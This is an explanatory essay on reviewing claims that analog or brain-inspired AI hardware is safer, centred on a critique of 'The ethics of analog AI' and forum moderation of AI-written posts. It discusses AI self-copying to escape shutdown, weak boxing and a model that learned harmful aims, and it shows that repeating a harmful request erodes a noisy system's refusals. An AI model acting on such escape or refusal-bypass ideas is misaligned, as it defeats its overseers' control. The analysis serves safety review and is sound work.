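Nobody knows yet how a new proposal will turn out, so a reviewer has to find the weak step in its argument. These seven questions cover the errors described so far.

1. What is the claim in the form "P, therefore S"? P is a physical property of the hardware, and S is what the author infers about the system. The claim passes if it names one of each and gives the steps between them. "The reply arrived within 10 milliseconds, therefore the chip is within 1,500 kilometres" passes. "Brain-inspired chips are safer" fails, because neither half is specific enough to check.
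2. Is S about cost, computability, content, values, experience or physical security? The claim passes if the evidence is of the same kind as S. A power meter can support a claim about cost and a theorem can support one about computability, but neither supports a claim about values.
3. Does any key word change meaning on the way? The claim passes if the author can replace the word with one definition throughout and every step stays true. "Embedded" can describe a rule that engineers stored in a chip's memory, or a value that a system will not give up. "Native" can mean that a circuit handles three voltage levels directly, or that doubt comes naturally to it. "Binary", "analog" and "uncertainty" need the same check.
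4. Does the argument survive emulation? The claim passes if the author accepts that an ordinary computer could do the same job, or names the physical property that emulation loses and explains how it leads to S.
5. Does the argument need exact real numbers or zero noise? The claim passes if the effect remains with approximate inputs and as much noise as real devices have.
6. What assigns the content, and what happens when that assignment is wrong? This matters whenever the hardware is supposed to act on something like "harm" or "doubt". The claim passes if the author identifies the person, label or classifier that decides which cases count, reports how often it errs, and describes what the system does then. A claim about electricity use can skip this question.
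7. What experiment would show the effect? The claim passes if the author describes a test that measures S itself, includes a fair comparison with ordinary hardware, and could come out against the claim.

The experiment also needs enough prompts. Suppose a model complies with 45 percent of jailbreak prompts on a digital chip, and the author expects an analog chip to reduce this to 39 percent. With 400 prompts per chip, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 7 points. The author would need roughly 1,100 prompts per chip for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, or fewer if both chips receive the same prompts and the answers are compared pair by pair.

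### The claims in *The ethics of analog AI*

In *The ethics of analog AI*, Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026) ask when it is ethically better to run an AI on analog than on digital hardware. Gitta Kutyniok, one of the four authors, also co-wrote the theorems on BSS machines. The paper is careful to acknowledge that nobody can build a BSS machine and that brain-inspired chips can be digital, and it offers a research agenda rather than finished results.

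The paper concludes that analog AI seems safer where dangerous abilities might emerge, while digital AI is better for keeping a system to specific values. The table restates the paper's main claims about energy, explainability and safety in the form of the first two questions.

| Claim | P: the hardware | S: what follows | Kind of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Analog hardware calculates with physical quantities | The AI uses less electricity | Cost |
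| Explainability in theory | Analog computing works directly with real numbers | People can better understand how a result came about | Content |
| Harder copying | Each analog device is slightly different | The AI can't easily copy itself to escape shutdown | Physical security |
| Natural confinement | An analog program is fixed in the hardware | The AI stays within its task | Physical security |
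| Harder merging | Each analog device is slightly different | Developers can't easily combine systems | Cost |
| Modular design | Brain-like analog AI needs separate modules | People can find the part responsible for an outcome | Content |
| Specific values | Digital hardware repeats its results more exactly | Digital AI keeps to chosen values better | Values |

The energy claim is the easiest to accept. Karfakis and Gupta cite studies projecting that models that fit on analog arrays would run with 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. But Kiener and colleagues give a partly mistaken reason for the saving. They attribute digital computers' memory bottleneck to converting incoming data into binary digits, when the bottleneck comes mainly from moving weights between memory and processor. Typical analog arrays also convert data, both on the way in and on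 the way out.

The claim about explainability in theory fails because a key word shifts in meaning from understanding to accuracy. Kiener and colleagues define explainability in a standard way, as the level of understanding of how a system reached a result. They then argue that analog computing avoids rounding, like measuring a curve with a flexible tape instead of a rigid ruler. That would make the result more accurate, but a bank customer would not understand a refusal any better if the bank's computer had calculated it to a thousand digits. The advantage also requires exact real numbers, and Kiener and colleagues concede that noise undermines it in practice.

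### Copying and merging

The first safety claim concerns the risk that an advanced AI will see its off-switch as a threat to its objectives and copy itself to other machines before anyone uses the switch. Kiener and colleagues argue that analog hardware reduces this risk because weights are much harder to copy between analog systems. They cite a magazine interview with Geoffrey Hinton, whose argument is sound for a machine that has learned to depend on the irregularities of its own circuits.

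In much current analog AI, however, the weights start as a digital file, so an AI trying to escape from the analog chip would only need that file. For example, *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) describes a system that automatically loads trained models onto IBM's Hermes analog chip.

The claim therefore passes if it is limited to machines with no digital original. The paper can answer the emulation question by naming the irregularities of the particular device as the property that emulation loses. But a digital emulation of the machine would be a working copy, so the paper also needs an estimate of how long it would take to make one. An experiment could give a team full access to a trained device and measure how long they take to reproduce, say, 95 percent of its performance on another machine.

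The merging claim covers two activities. The first is averaging the weights of several networks so that each benefits from what the others learned. Device differences make this harder, under the same condition as before. The second is connecting finished systems so that they work together. Kiener and colleagues worry that dangerous abilities could arise when developers integrate several AIs, but integration usually requires only a connection. For example, an analog system that designs chemicals could send instructions as text to another that runs a laboratory robot, and neither would need the other's weights.

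Analog chips already work in groups. Feng and colleagues measured noise in a hybrid cluster of 16 analog chips. Analog hardware doesn't prevent two systems from exchanging digital messages, so this half of the claim fails.

### Natural confinement

"Boxing" an AI means restricting its input and output channels so that it has little contact with the world. Kiener and colleagues argue that analog AI is naturally boxed, because it is less flexible than digital AI and its programs are fixed to the hardware. This argument confuses being confined to one task with being confined to few channels. An analog speech recogniser connected to the internet is not boxed even though it has only one task, while a general-purpose laptop that can run any program is boxed if it is kept in a locked room with no network connection.

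The premise is also doubtful, because fixed weights can serve many purposes. Li and colleagues keep a language model's main weights fixed on analog arrays and train a small set of additional weights to adapt it to new tasks. Even without the additional weights, a general language model on an analog chip can answer questions about medicine, law or explosives.

Kiener and colleagues describe on-chip learning and online adaptation as enormous advantages of brain-inspired hardware. They also recommend analog AI for work towards artificial general intelligence, where a system limited to one task would be of little use. If the system is general enough for that work, its designers can't rely on its narrowness to keep it safe.

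The confinement claim is also in tension with the copying claim. A machine becomes hard to copy by learning on its own circuits, so those circuits must be able to change, but confinement requires them to stay fixed. An engineer might get both by letting the machine learn and then permanently disabling the parts that write new weights. The proposal would need to specify that design and give evidence that it works. Someone could test it by giving a skilled team a month to make the device do a task it wasn't built for.

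### Explainability through modular design

The fourth safety claim is based on the brain's specialised regions for functions such as vision and memory. Kiener and colleagues reason that an AI closely imitating the brain would need to use analog computing and be highly modular. People could then see how the modules work together to produce an outcome. Kiener and colleagues call this "systemic explainability" and consider it more relevant to catching dangerous new abilities than tracing individual calculations is.

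Modules may well help, but digital systems can have them too. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. Such models run on ordinary chips, and *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) divides them between analog and digital hardware. A digital emulation of a modular analog system would have the same modules, so the claim fails as an argument for analog chips.

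Analog chips could still improve explainability indirectly if they push engineers towards modular systems. Kiener and colleagues suggest that engineers might need modules to limit the effects of analog noise. The mixture-of-experts paper also cites evidence that such models scale better than conventional ones on a three-dimensional analog design. But training determines what each expert does, which need not be a task that a person could name.

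Someone therefore has to work out what each module does, which raises the question of how content is assigned. Suppose a robot has 20 modules, and its engineers label one "navigation" because the robot gets lost when they switch it off. That module might also predict where people will be, and an inspector who trusted the label would miss this. An ability can also come from several modules acting together. Twenty modules form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so inspecting each module alone leaves many combinations unchecked.

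To test the claim, researchers could plant a known dangerous ability in a modular system and in an equally capable non-modular one, run both on the same chip, and compare how often inspectors find it. Repeating the test on another type of chip would show whether the hardware made any difference.

### Whether digital systems keep to specific values better

Kiener and colleagues call analog computing "less controllable" when developers want an AI to adhere to specific values, because it is imprecise and doesn't repeat its results exactly. They argue that digital AI is more reliable, learns more efficiently and has calculations that are easier to trace. This is subtler than claiming that a chip contains ethics, because it concerns how firmly a system keeps its values, whatever those values are.

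"Reliable" still has two meanings here. A reliable system can be one that gives the same output for the same input, or one that consistently steers towards what people want. Digital chips help with repeatability. But the language model that acquired harmful aims after training on insecure code also ran on digital chips, and better repeatability would only have made its harmful answers more consistent.

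Repeatability has some safety value. Suppose a digital system always refuses the same 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, while a noisy analog one has a 99 percent chance of refusing any request each time it is made. If a user makes each request once, the digital system helps with 100 of them and the analog one with about 10. But if a user repeats one request 100 times, the analog system has a 63 percent chance of helping at least once, whereas repetition never changes the digital system's 900 refusals. This supports the paper's concern about noise, but digital chatbots that choose their words partly at random have the same weakness.

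Engineering can also reduce analog unreliability. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.98 percent on a reasoning test under analog noise and 70.74 percent after researchers trained a small set of additional weights to compensate. These scores measure ability and provide little evidence about values. Kiener and colleagues cite research on how the choice of hardware can affect outcomes, and therefore fairness, but they cite no experiment that compares a model's values on analog and digital chips.

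| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Pass | Engineers can measure it, although the paper gives a partly mistaken cause |
| Explainability in theory | Fail | It treats accuracy as understanding, and it needs exact real numbers |
| Harder copying | Pass for some machines | It holds for machines that learn on their own circuits, but not for those that load weights from a file |
| Natural confinement | Fail | A device with one task can have open channels, and fixed weights can serve many tasks |
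| Harder merging | Partial pass | Device differences hinder averaging weights, but not connecting systems |
| Modular design | Fail as a reason to choose analog | Digital systems can have the same modules |
| Specific values | Partial pass | Digital behaviour is easier to reproduce and test, but the paper gives no evidence that digital hardware leads to better values |

The claims that pass also apply to different machines. The energy saving is best supported for arrays loaded with ready-made models, which are easy to copy, while the machines that are hard to copy are still small and experimental. A developer who bought an "analog AI" because of this paper might get one benefit without the other.

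### Mistakes reviewers make

Emulating a computer preserves the steps of its computation, but not its speed, electricity use or resistance to tampering. A reviewer who has just learned about universality may overlook this and write, "Any computer can emulate any other, so the choice of chip is irrelevant to safety." A reviewer who applied that reasoning to Kiener and colleagues would dismiss the energy claim and the sound part of the copying claim along with the weak ones. A better comment would be, "The chip does not determine what the system can represent. Please report the energy used per request and the accuracy one day after loading the weights."

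Another mistake is to reject a useful device because its inventor explains it badly. Ternary Moral Logic's claims about a third voltage level are confused, but its separate circuit, which blocks every action until a check is complete, could be valuable. A reviewer who writes "The theory of ternary doubt is wrong, so the design has no safety value" rejects the circuit along with the theory. The reviewer could instead write, "The separate circuit would give the same protection with two ordinary voltage levels, so I recommend keeping it and dropping the argument about voltage."

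A review of IMCA+, the design that ties moral rules to a machine's consciousness, doesn't need to settle whether machines can be conscious or whether consciousness is just computation. Specialists still disagree on both questions. The review can say, "Even if this machine were conscious, the proposal gives no reason to expect it to behave morally." Some reviewers treat the dispute about consciousness as closed. One might write that "machines cannot be conscious, so this cannot work", and another that the special hardware is pointless because consciousness is just computation.

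Reviewers also judge proposals by their style or author. The comment "This reads like chatbot output from someone with no affiliation" doesn't address the argument. Neither does "The authors include a leading mathematician, so the technical claims are presumably sound". Kutyniok's theorems are correct, but they don't bear on whether an analog chip confines an AI. The journal is a poor guide too, since *AI and Ethics* published both this paper and Goukassian's article on Ternary Moral Logic.

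Base rates are a better reason for suspicion. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* warns that many more people have wrongly believed they made a discovery with an AI's help than have made one. That can justify spending less time on a submission, but a reviewer can't use it to find which step of the argument is wrong.

### How forums handle the volume

Many hardware proposals first appear on discussion sites, where volunteers and small teams have more text than they can check. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed*, a daily reader of the EA Forum complains of days with 15 to 20 posts, many of them long, by new users and apparently written by AI. Reading the full IMCA+ paper at 250 words a minute would take more than 3 hours and 40 minutes, not counting the time needed to check its formal proofs.

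LessWrong, a site where people discuss AI safety, reviews every new user's first submission. Its standard reasons for rejection, listed in LessWrong's *Rejected Content Section*, include:

- basic or low-quality writing about AI
- no engagement with earlier discussion of the topic
- an introduction that doesn't make the main point clear
- muddled reasoning, such as strange premises without support or conclusions that don't follow
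- missing basics of good reasoning, such as clear definitions and stated uncertainty

The site makes rejected posts public, usually with an explanation, so anyone can look for mistakes. Authors can appeal to the moderators, who acknowledge that they can be wrong and often disagree with each other.

LessWrong rejected the announcement of *Intrinsic Moral Consciousness Architecture-Plus (IMCA+)* for three reasons: reliance on AI-written text, insufficient quality, and being "difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags". The moderators conceded that the post might be "totally fine", but said they don't have enough time to find the flaws in speculative theories. They recommended writing a short post built around the strongest argument. That is good advice, but it doesn't mention the missing step from consciousness to moral behaviour, so an author could follow it and still make the same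 mistake.

*LW moderation* (2023) explains that a moderator with a fixed ability to judge posts can let in fewer poor ones only by rejecting more good ones. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submissions contain a worthwhile argument, and a filter rejects 95 percent of the poor submissions and 20 percent of the worthwhile ones. About 73 submissions get through, of which 24 are worthwhile. Readers save a lot of time, but they never see the other six worthwhile submissions.

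Automated detection of AI writing is even faster. A newer LessWrong policy requires authors to put AI-written text in labelled blocks, and the site automatically rejects a post if the text outside those blocks scores above a threshold on an AI detector. The moderators argue that readers want to know what the author believes. An author asked to defend a sentence may have to admit that an AI wrote it and that they aren't confident it is true.

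The EA Forum (2026) chose to label AI-written posts instead of banning them. Since July 2026, software has marked posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and readers decide what to do with that information. The moderators expect to miss some posts that contain a little AI writing.

A detector measures wording, which is a poor proxy for reasoning. One commenter on the EA Forum's policy pointed out that a person can retell an AI's mistaken research in their own words, while someone else can use an AI to draft an argument they have checked thoroughly. The label would warn readers only about the second post. *A letter to the Editor* complains that people who naturally write balanced, well-structured prose are the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

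Weak work also gets through. According to one comment on LessWrong's policy, moderators had recommended a post about solar storms whose plasma physics an expert found "mostly wrong". A moderator later accepted that the post probably had more errors than he would have wanted, but still thought its main point was sound. The confinement claim in *The ethics of analog AI* would probably pass all these filters too, because the paper is clear, cites earlier work and comes from established researchers.

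### A model review

A reviewer who saw a draft of *The ethics of analog AI* could have written:

> The paper addresses a useful question, and its advice to test analog devices for ageing, interference and changes in their surroundings is ready to use. The main problem is that "analog AI" refers to different machines in different claims, so the paper should include a table showing which device each safety claim applies to. The copying claim should be limited to machines that have no digital file of their weights, with an estimate of how long it would take to copy one. The merging claim should separate averaging weights from connecting finished systems, because analog hardware hinders only the first. The confinement claim should be withdrawn or limited to a device that nobody can adapt to new tasks, and the device's input and output channels should be discussed separately. The paper should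 credit the benefit of modules to modular design, and compare the analog system with a modular digital one. It should also replace "better suited for aligning systems with specific values" with "easier to test and reproduce". Supporting the stronger wording would require running the same weights on analog and digital chips, giving both the same 1,000 harmful and harmless requests several times, and comparing the refusals. The energy claim should stay, but its explanation needs correcting, because most of the saving comes from not moving the weights. I recommend publication once the confinement and values claims are revised, because readers may choose hardware based on them.
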